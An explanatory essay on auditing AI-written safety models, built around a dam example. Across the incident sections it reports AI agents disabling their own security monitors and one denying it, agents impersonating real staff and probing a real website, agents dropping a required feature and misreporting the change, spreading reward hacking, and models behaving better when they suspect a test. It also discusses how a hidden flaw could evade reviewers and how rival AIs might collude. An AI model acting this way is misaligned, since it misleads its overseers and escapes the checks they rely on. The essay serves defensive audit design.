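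Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well on this test as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had meanwhile replaced its monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, with the stronger Opus 4.8. Against the old monitor, Mythos Preview had reached 15% whether or not it could reason in writing first. The stronger monitor therefore offset all of Mythos 5.1's gain when the model could reason in writing first, but only part of it when it could not. On a similar test, SHADE-Arena, Mythos 5.1 did no better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more able to undermine its oversight than Mythos Preview had been.

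These figures measure ability, not inclination. They also come from computer tasks, where a monitor can detect suspicious commands. An AI that writes the false clause "the two gates fail independently" issues no suspicious command, and a monitor can't detect the error without information about the gates' shared power line. Detection rates could therefore be lower for flaws planted in a world model than for covert computer work.

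Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert abilities again. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that this weakens parts of its argument that the risk is low, but thinks the conclusion still holds because several other parts support it. Thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk remains low but objects to judging each new model by how it differs from the last. If every step looks too small to matter, Anthropic could keep repeating the argument after it has stopped being true.

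In 2025, researchers at Anthropic were not yet worried about sabotage by AI models that do research, because people would have noticed the deliberate underperformance seen at the time. But they expected these models to soon have the opportunity to sabotage safety research, for example by making promising experiments fail on purpose. Models now do much more of this work, and it is harder to be confident that human reviewers would notice sabotage. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that a model told to produce harmful training data could get it through a safety screen. Developers also use control protocols, which assume that a model may be hostile and limit what it can do.

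### Breaking rules to finish a task

On 3 October 2026, an OpenAI agent that was repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Its earlier instructions were to send no messages while it searched the workplace chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts too. In a case that OpenAI discovered three days later, another agent removed the safety monitor from a program it was moving so that the program would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI's suggestion that this could be "benign" over-persistence.

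OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. It told reporters it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI is testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored and look for reasons to justify doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

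A reckless agent removes a safeguard that is in its way and leaves the others alone. An agent that wants to escape oversight would also remove monitors that were not in its way, and would try to hide the change. Both October cases look like recklessness up to the denial. The denial may have been a lie, but agents also misreport their work by mistake, and two cases are too few to tell which happened. It would help to repeat the second task with a reference version that includes the monitor. If the agent still removed it, the removal could not be explained as following the reference version.

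Where auditors should look depends on whether the author is reckless or aims to mislead. A reckless author puts errors where they make its task easier, so auditors can start with the clauses the proof depends on. An author that aims to mislead also needs the proof to succeed, but it will put the error in whichever of those clauses it expects auditors to skip.

Anthropic judged some of its own models reckless in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests they had been told were simulations, because someone had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. The models kept to the assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. But anyone who relies on a model's explanations should worry that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite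 clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet access was real, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked.

Mythos 5's behavior therefore did not depend on the belief it gave as its reason for attacking. Similarly, if a comment in a world model justifies a constant jam rate as standard practice, that may not be why the author chose it. Auditors need to check such a justification against evidence, even if they think the author is honest.

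An agent can also deceive people simply because deception helps with its task. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked about 40 agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* (2026) that the agents probed the real website of Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the problem set. Within three hours they made 36,411 requests and sent 487 messages, some under the names of real Epoch AI employees. Nobody had told them to break into anything or impersonate anyone. When Trajectory Labs moved them to an isolated environment, they tried to switch off a simulated device that restricted their network access.

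The instruction never to stop was extreme, and the task was impossible. An engineer could unknowingly create a similar situation by telling agents to keep working until the verifier accepts a controller for a dam that no controller can operate safely. An agent under this pressure has a reason to change the world model and misdescribe the change, even if it doesn't care what happens to the town.

### Models that suspect a test

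Newer Claude models break out of test environments much less often. Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

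However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict, so it also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings.

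Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The test results are direct evidence against a readiness to sabotage, and they are stronger evidence than an absence of incidents because the model had the opportunity. But thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that the model is much more aware of being tested than its predecessor, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

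In a line of reasoning that thezvi quotes, Argon considered a "compiler hijack", apparently a trick of the kind Ken Thompson described. It decided against it, reasoning that it would otherwise end up in a research paper as a famous example of deceptive AI. Google hoped the model would decline to sabotage, but its stated reason for declining would not apply to a model that was sure nobody was watching.

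Developers can read such lines only as long as models write their reasoning openly, as Argon does by default. According to thezvi, when Argon has a motive, it can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This is moderately good news for auditors because writing a convincing world model is hard, so an author that had to hide its reasoning throughout might produce a visibly worse one. But the author might need to hide its reasoning only while it chose a single number.

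Training can accidentally make a model's reasoning less informative. In one training run, Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had become more honest. Auditors of an AI-written specification should therefore ask whether the developer ever rewarded or penalized the content of the AI's reasoning during training.

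### A disputed case of a dropped requirement

Late in November 2026, several developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning work, and Anthropic denied it. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes the most detailed accusation, from Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper. Nobody outside Keeper is known to have confirmed it. If Kozloski's account is right, AI agents removed a requirement that people had told them to keep, then reported the removal as a fix.

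Keeper's staff told Claude to test every preference members stated about a partner's looks, including skin tone, and to keep each one unless it made the matching less accurate. Claude agreed. Within two hours, by Keeper's timeline, one helper agent had labeled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another had added skin tone. Two days later, Claude shortened an update for the company's leaders, and the new version no longer mentioned skin tone. A review agent advised that a human should decide. The agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems".

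About 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Some lost preferences unrelated to skin tone, because the code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone. For example, a member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes also lost the request for blue eyes. In November, Claude drafted a message telling the head of machine learning that every preference was included.

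Kozloski calls this intentional sabotage, but the evidence for intent is poor. The original finding came from Google's Gemini 4 Neon after Kozloski asked it to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question. Neon also summarized the timeline. The timeline is consistent with one agent inventing a label and others mistaking it for policy. A saboteur probably wouldn't have had its own review agent ask for a human decision. The false message in November is harder to explain this way, though its author may have lost track of what other agents had deleted.

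An even weaker complaint comes from a pixel artist who goes by Astropulse. Astropulse compared two image models, one built with Claude's help and one built with Neon. The first was still producing broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the second produced clean ones after 4,000. Astropulse also says that Claude ignored explicit instructions and that all tests had passed. But one comparison between two different designs cannot show whether the cause was sabotage or poor engineering.

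A safety limit could disappear from a specification the same way the skin-tone preferences did. One agent might set the limit aside for a reason that sounds responsible, a second might leave it out of a summary, and a third might then delete the code that no longer seems to have a purpose. Whatever the agents intended, people who read only the summaries would learn late that the limit was gone.

### What human and AI reviewers notice

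Reviewers look harder when a result surprises them. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organization. The applicants completed a coding task in which a simple mistake was easy to make. The task was randomized so that the mistake led either to a result they would expect or to one that looked wrong. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake when the result looked wrong.

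The applicants were checking their own code for an honest mistake, so the figure does not apply directly to auditors, but the effect probably runs in the same direction. People who commission a safety proof expect it to succeed, and a planted flaw makes it succeed. Auditors could weaken this bias by examining the world model before they learn whether the verifier found a proof.

AI reviewers can check material that human reviewers may skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, including reviews by AI models. Several were impressed that the models had read the code behind a paper. One admitted that they don't regularly do this themselves because it takes too much time. In one paper's raw code, a model found an apparent error that would make the core data wrong, and another scientist wrote that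 a human reviewer would not have opened that code.

In one paper, a model found that the researchers had used their test data to choose between versions of their program, which makes the program look more accurate than it is. An AI that writes a world model could likewise choose between versions using the records that auditors had set aside for testing. The scientist who confirmed the error used Claude Code, so the confirmation also came from an AI.

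Large-scale tests suggest what share of security flaws a good AI reviewer finds. Anthropic gave its models 1,829 known vulnerabilities to rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, missing about 190, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Mythos 5.2's rate for unknown flaws may be lower, because these had all been published and could have appeared in its training data.

When a stronger model searches the same code, it finds flaws that weaker models missed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had spent the year removing bugs with a series of Claude models. Each round left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model the firm tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

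These were mostly mistakes by programmers who were not trying to fool an AI. The LinuxArena figures are closer to what we would see with a planted flaw, because the model was trying to get past its reviewer, but they concern actions on a computer and not the contents of a specification. For world models, the Firefox result suggests a precaution that takes little effort. Auditors can keep every AI-written file and have it re-examined whenever a stronger reviewer becomes available, so that a flaw has to get past reviewers that its author could not have tested it against.

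## Second authors, rival models and the risk of collusion

A reviewer who reads a finished world model has to notice what its author left out. A second AI that writes a model of the same dam, without seeing the first one, may simply include the missing part. A program can then compare the two models and send every difference to a person. A planted flaw gets past this comparison only if the second author makes the same error, by accident or on purpose.

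The practice of comparing separately written specifications is older than language models. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a team that wrote two specifications separately in a formal language and used mathematical methods to find inconsistencies between them before anyone wrote the program. In another project, one person wrote specifications in three different languages, so little differed except the notation. Asking a single AI to write the same world model in two programming languages would have the same weakness.

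### Two models of one dam

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each model the reservoir from the same drawings and records. A and B may describe the dam in different terms, so people first list the quantities that both models must predict, such as the water level and the position of each gate. A program then calculates the probability of many events under each model.

| Event during a flood | Model A | Model B |
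|---|---|---|
| The first gate jams | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The second gate jams | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both gates jam | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 |

The models predict the same water level on every ordinary day, so replaying the historical record reveals no difference. Their predictions for each gate on its own also match. The program finds the hundredfold difference only if it compares combinations of events. It can do this for every pair of components in a large model, which would take an expert years by hand.

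The comparison shows the auditor what to check, though it doesn't settle which model is right. In model B, both gates depend on one power line, and a single random number decides whether that line fails. Model A has no such line. Someone can now inspect the cables at the dam to see whether the gates share one.

To compare two specifications, a solver searches for a sequence of events that one accepts and the other rejects. If one author's specification checks the water level only at the end of the day and the other's checks it every hour, the solver returns a sequence in which water runs over the dam in the afternoon and falls below the crest by midnight.

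Honest authors simplify in different ways, so most differences between their models will be harmless, and a saboteur could add more harmless differences to hide the one that matters. Auditors can rank the differences by their effect on the verdict. They replace one clause of model A with its counterpart from model B, run the verifier again, and first examine the replacements that make the proof fail.

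They can also avoid choosing between the models by treating them as a set, which Dalrymple and colleagues allow, and demanding a proof that holds in both. But either author can then block a good controller by being too cautious, and blocking a good controller is dangerous at a dam.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have long tried something similar, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the versions run side by side and vote on each result. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), engineers first proposed this in 1978 but used it mainly in safety-critical systems because of the cost. Now that AI can write programs cheaply, people are trying it again.

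The method can give very high reliability if the versions fail independently, and Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

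Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 or so expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Programs written in different places still failed on the same cases. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 cases, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Around half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student made the same geometry mistake even though the specification was clear. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these students checked only one of the two angles.

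Shared failures are a bigger problem for voting than for an audit. When programs vote during operation, a shared failure can cause a wrong launch, but an auditor who compares them beforehand needs only one case where they differ. The geometry slip caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of those cases too. Comparing these two programs would have revealed the slip in the other 194 cases. Comparison fails when two authors make errors with exactly the same effects, or when both work from the same faulty drawing.

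Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misstating what it did, and stress that it tested only one aspect of the method, whether failures are statistically independent. In a further analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop the versions would do little to reduce shared failures. Giving two copies of one AI different tools or instructions may also do little to reduce the failures they share.

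Auditors can't easily prove that two authors are independent, either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. As with a rare trigger, ruling out a shared error that occurs in one case in a million would take about 3 million tests, and auditors would need to know the right answer to each.

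### How often AI models make the same mistake

If three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, only 0.8% of flaws get past all three when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they all miss the same flaws. Even if only half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 10% of flaws get past all three.

Different language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

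Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. An engineer who has not seen the AI's version may therefore be a better second author than another AI for the parts of a world model that matter most.

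A benchmark on Colombian law shows why auditors should investigate differences rather than put them to a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a person who looked into every disagreement would have had a chance to correct about nine out of ten of the majority's errors.

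All these results concern unintentional mistakes on short questions, and some of the models are old. The results don't give a rate for errors in world models. But since accuracy and shared errors tend to rise together, auditors have no reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

### AI judges that favor their own work

When two models of the dam disagree, developers may be tempted to let an AI decide which is right. Kim and colleagues tested AI judges by using one model's answers to grade the others. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake itself, so each judge overrated the models that were less accurate than it was. Judges most overrated models from their own company or family.

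AI judges may also prefer their own work, and progress in AI may not remove this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 AI models, in which more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more so. An AI that wrote one of two rival world models should therefore not choose between them. It could still trace a difference between them to the clauses that cause it, because a person can check the result.

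### Cheating that spreads without a plan

Authors can lose their independence just by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. Agents could pass the test only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade, but they could also report it as faulty. In the team experiments, a shared file listed the code that teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

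Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that seeing a cheat leads to more cheating because an accepted cheat signals that the group tolerates cheating, and because even a rejected one contains working code that passes the test.

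Cheating also spread between neighbors in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating as long as the system hadn't accepted the cheat. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

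Not every model shows the effect, since Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The rates may also be quite different for world models, because Vaid used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

The same thing could happen with the clause "the two gates fail independently". It lets the verifier find a proof, so the system accepts it. Other agents that see it in a shared file may then copy it without intending to deceive. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping the authors' files apart until everyone has submitted, and by using a fresh agent for each model. When Vaid gave a new problem to a fresh agent that had only its predecessor's notes, earlier exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference. ARIA's planned database, which many agents draw on, would need such barriers for assumptions about the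 world, but not for proved theorems.

### Whether rival systems would collude

Collusion is deliberate cooperation between AI systems that are supposed to check one another, unlike copying a cheat, which requires no agreement. Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can prevent collusion by design, even among superintelligent systems. The table lists his conditions for doing this and how an audit of the reservoir model could apply them.

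| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Five authors write models instead of two |
| A plan that works even if some refuse | A plan that fails if anyone refuses | The proof has to hold in every model |
| Similar systems | Different histories and opposed goals | The authors come from different companies, and developers reward critics for finding flaws |
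| Free communication | Few and narrow channels | No author can read another's file |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | One decision that others can't see | Each author submits once |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No such knowledge | Authors don't learn who else is writing |

Most of these measures take little effort and improve quality anyway. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler says that people should give separate systems the jobs of proposing plans, criticizing them and carrying them out. He adds that one large model could in principle fill any or all of these roles. The systems would then no longer be diverse, and Drexler accepts that people must sometimes treat several copies of a model as a single source of information.

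Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that such arrangements would hold. If twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, he expects them to find a way, perhaps one that nobody had thought of. They may not even need to communicate, because each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. Giving two systems conflicting goals might not prevent this, because both could still prefer a deal to being shut down. Yudkowsky grants that systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubts that developers can train such systems. He also objects that AI systems built to expose each other's lies have to be good at thinking about deception.

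Drexler replies that the claim is only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute it. That is logically correct, but the people who rely on the dam need to know that their own arrangement works. Nobody can yet test this on systems much smarter than people.

Dalrymple finds Drexler's case convincing for large, carefully designed ensembles. But he sides with Yudkowsky on unconstrained two-player games, where he expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become more capable. This counts against relying on just two authors, or on one author and one critic.

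Misaligned authors may need very little coordination to plant the same flaw in their world models. Suppose five of them can't communicate, but each knows that a flaw will survive only if all five plant it. If each picked at random from the same ten flaws, all five would match once in 10,000 tries. But some flaws are better choices than others. Assuming that gates are independent is an obvious choice because honest engineers often do it too, so several authors could settle on that flaw without communicating. Auditors can make this harder by checking for the most obvious flaws themselves, even if the models agree closely.

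### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, the second AI attacks the author's claims in front of a human judge and doesn't have to write a model of its own. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018. The hope is that a judge who can't check the whole argument can still check the one step the debaters disagree on.

Suppose the author claims that a calculation of about a million steps puts the dam's risk below the limit, and the critic says the result is wrong. The judge asks the author for the value halfway through. If the critic disputes that value, they repeat the process on the first half, and otherwise on the second. After 20 rounds, a single step is left, which the judge can check by hand. A critic that can do the calculation correctly will always lead the judge to a false step if the result is wrong, while an honest author can defend every step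 if it is right.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved more generally that if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to efficient calculations can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play may require far more computation than any real debater has. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version for problems that a feasible computation can solve. In this version, an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more.

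These results hold only if the honest side can find the false step. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can prevent this by making an argument too large to check. Suppose an author supports its model with 1,000 plausible statements about motors, cables and valves, exactly one of which is false. The critic may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, for example because similar dams fail more often, without knowing which statement is false. If it has to pick one at random for the judge to examine, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The author may not know which statement is false either.

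Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy in 2025. The prover breaks its claim into smaller statements, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a statement and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process with the chosen statement until they reach one that the judge can check. If one of 1,000 statements is false and the estimator can't tell which, it can give each a probability of 99.9%. A prover that can't tell which one is false has no reliable way to gain by challenging any of them.

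They proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its statements don't change the conclusion much. A chain of 1,000 statements that all have to be true isn't stable. If each has an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chain has only a 37% chance. The argument for the reservoir controller may not be stable either, because the verdict changes when the share of gate failures with a common cause passes about 0.099, and the dam's records aren't precise enough to distinguish 0.09 from 0.11.

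Every version of debate also assumes that both sides are trying to win. If the author and the critic both want the controller approved, the critic can attack a harmless clause, lose the argument, and leave the judge more confident than before. Auditors can test a critic by inserting known flaws into some of the models it receives. A critic that doesn't report them is useless or dishonest, but reporting them doesn't show that it is honest, because it may have recognized the test.

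## Limiting the author's choices and the damage of a missed flaw

Some defenses help even when debates, audits and rival models fail to reveal a flaw. Developers can choose an author that has less reason to plant one, and they can leave fewer decisions to that author. The dam's owner can also limit how much harm an approved controller could do before someone notices a problem.

### An author with no stake in the answer

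Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people lose control only of systems that combine intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its only action would be to report probabilities, and its designers would try to keep it from forming goals.

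Suppose engineers ask the system how likely both gates are to jam in the same flood. It considers many theories of how the gates work, giving more weight to those that explain the data well and have short descriptions. Its answer is the weighted average of their predictions, so a theory in which the gates share a power line counts even if it isn't the leading one. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to pursue a plan across them.

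Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published a more formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It describes two requirements that should remove the motive for sabotage. The first concerns the training data. If a manual contains the claim that the gates have separate power supplies, the data record only that the claim appears there, and the AI has to estimate whether it is true. The AI therefore learns to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, instead of imitating it.

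The other requirement, consequence-invariance, forbids developers from rewarding an answer for what happens after someone uses it. For example, they could not reward the author when the verifier finds a proof. An author trained this way would still make mistakes, but nothing in its training would push those mistakes toward places reviewers don't check. Average detection rates would then be a fair guide to how many errors get past review.

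### What LawZero has proved

The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

Suppose randomly initialized predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply any group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

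Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider harms that require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. In their example, a predictor that screens a chatbot's replies causes the harm only if it misjudges 10,000 of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes them all. But a single plausible clause about two gates can make a world model fail, and at the same illustrative rate, one predictor in 100 would write it. The theorem is therefore much less reassuring about an author of world models than about a predictor that would have to deceive people thousands of times.

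Nobody can compute C or R directly, and experiments could show that R is too large but not prove that it is small. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has rigged the data. If another AI prepares the data, it could record the manual's claim about separate power supplies as a measurement, and an honest predictor would then treat the claim as true. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may also contain beliefs that don't appear in its written explanations.

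LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test them. The experimental study in LawZero's *Research* list instead examines whether existing language models notice when researchers disturb their internal activity. Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier model would cost billions. Critics in the same discussion worry that LawZero's approach will arrive too late to matter.

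LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to make such a guardrail by retraining an existing frontier model. They expected a model to be free of the tendency to imitate people only if it was trained from scratch. The version developers could use soonest may therefore already have absorbed human goals.

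People's questions can also reintroduce goals. If engineers ask which clauses would get a controller approved, an honest answer may include "the two gates fail independently". They should instead ask whether the gates share a cause of failure, before they mention a controller.

Some questions have more than one correct answer because people act on the answer. If the AI predicts that the gates will work reliably, the owner may use them often, which keeps them from rusting. If it predicts that they will jam, the owner may leave them shut until they jam. Either prediction comes true, so an AI that is free to pick one chooses what happens to the gates. Engineers can avoid this by asking for the probability assuming nobody acts on the answer. The 2026 design instead leaves the choice to ordinary code, with criteria that people can audit.

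### An author that knows too little to plan

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a theorem-proving agent in which one model translates mathematical texts into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and both learn from the successes. Computer science papers might teach such an agent how to hide a backdoor, but it would know so little about dams or the people who live below them that it could hardly choose a flaw that floods a town.

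Training can still favor bad translations, because a vacuous statement is easy to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore count a translation as correct only if it also helps to prove the same kinds of results as the original text. This check works in mathematics, where theorems build on one another, but it would work less well for a dam's safety requirement, since few other results depend on it.

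Such an agent could not write the reservoir model on its own, but people could list the dam's parts and connections and have the agent turn the list into equations. The agent would then have no opportunity to leave out the power line, but people would have to do much of the work that AI was supposed to do for them.

One compromise is to use an AI that specializes in a single field. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested distilling such specialists from a general Scientist AI, that is, training smaller systems on its output. A specialist in hydraulics could write most of the reservoir model without knowing how auditors work. However, it might miss a connection to the electrical system that a generalist would see, and any habitual error of the general system could pass to all its specialists.

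### Decisions that people keep

People can write the main safety requirement themselves even if AI writes most of the detail beneath it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can require that a car not hit anything, even though nobody can write a formula for recognizing a pedestrian. For the dam, they can require that water not rise above the surveyed height of the crest or the town's flood wall.

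They can then sign the statement and its definitions digitally, and set the verifier to reject any version that doesn't match the signature. If an agent drops a requirement while tidying up, as Keeper's agents reportedly did with its members' preferences, the check fails at once. A signature doesn't make the statement complete, though. People who write short requirements by hand may still forget to require enough water for the river's fish or the town's taps.

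The author can submit its work below the signed statement in small changes that one expert can understand. Reviewing 200,000 lines in pieces of 50 takes 4,000 reviews, or 2,000 hours at half an hour each. Reading the whole file once at the same speed would take just as long.

But a saboteur can divide a flaw between two changes. Suppose the first adds a function that simulates one gate in a flood by randomly sampling whether the power line fails, then whether the motor does. The second calls this function once for each gate. Each change looks correct, but the program now samples the failure of the shared power line separately for each gate, so the simulated gates again fail independently.

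To catch this, a program can recalculate the main risks after every change. If a tenth of gate failures shared a cause in the earlier model, the second change lowers the probability of a double failure from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in a million. Reviewers can demand physical evidence for any change that lowers a risk, however small the edit.

They can also have the author start from a model that allows any connection between the gates, so that the author must justify each possibility it later rules out. If the author leaves out the wiring, the model is then too cautious rather than too lax, but it may reject every useful controller until people have gathered a lot of evidence.

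Every constant and assumption needs a recorded reason, since an unexplained constant may hide a choice that serves its author. The record should include the measurement that supports the value and the person who checked it. Where several formulas fit the data, it should also list the alternatives and whether the system passes under each. In the flood example, the record would show that the controller passes with the thin-tailed formula and fails with the heavy-tailed one. If one change in ten contains a constant that takes four hours to trace, this work adds 1,600 hours to the review.

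### Why the simplest model can be the wrong one

A preference for simple models makes it harder to add hidden instructions. Bengio and colleagues calculated in 2025 that ten extra bits of description reduce a theory's initial weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A secret agenda would probably need many more than ten bits, and would also have to avoid making the theory's predictions worse.

But leaving something out makes a theory shorter. A theory is simpler than the truth if it assumes that gates fail independently, jam at a constant rate or never stick open. Suppose it takes ten extra bits to describe a shared cause of gate failures. Forty years of monthly tests without a double failure would hardly distinguish the theory with a shared cause from the one with independent gates, so the latter keeps about 1,000 times as much weight. The weighted average then puts the probability of a double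 failure at about 1.1 in a million, when the true value is about 101 in a million.

A reliable wiring diagram could easily outweigh the ten bits, but only if someone includes it in the data. Auditors should therefore prefer simpler models only among those that contain every connection on a list people made themselves. Among these, a simpler model is easier to read and has fewer places to hide a flaw. If the records don't settle which model is right, auditors should keep the one that predicts the higher risk, even if it is longer.

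### Permission for a month

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. A shorter period makes the proof easier because the verifier has to consider fewer steps, but it can also make the result look better than it is.

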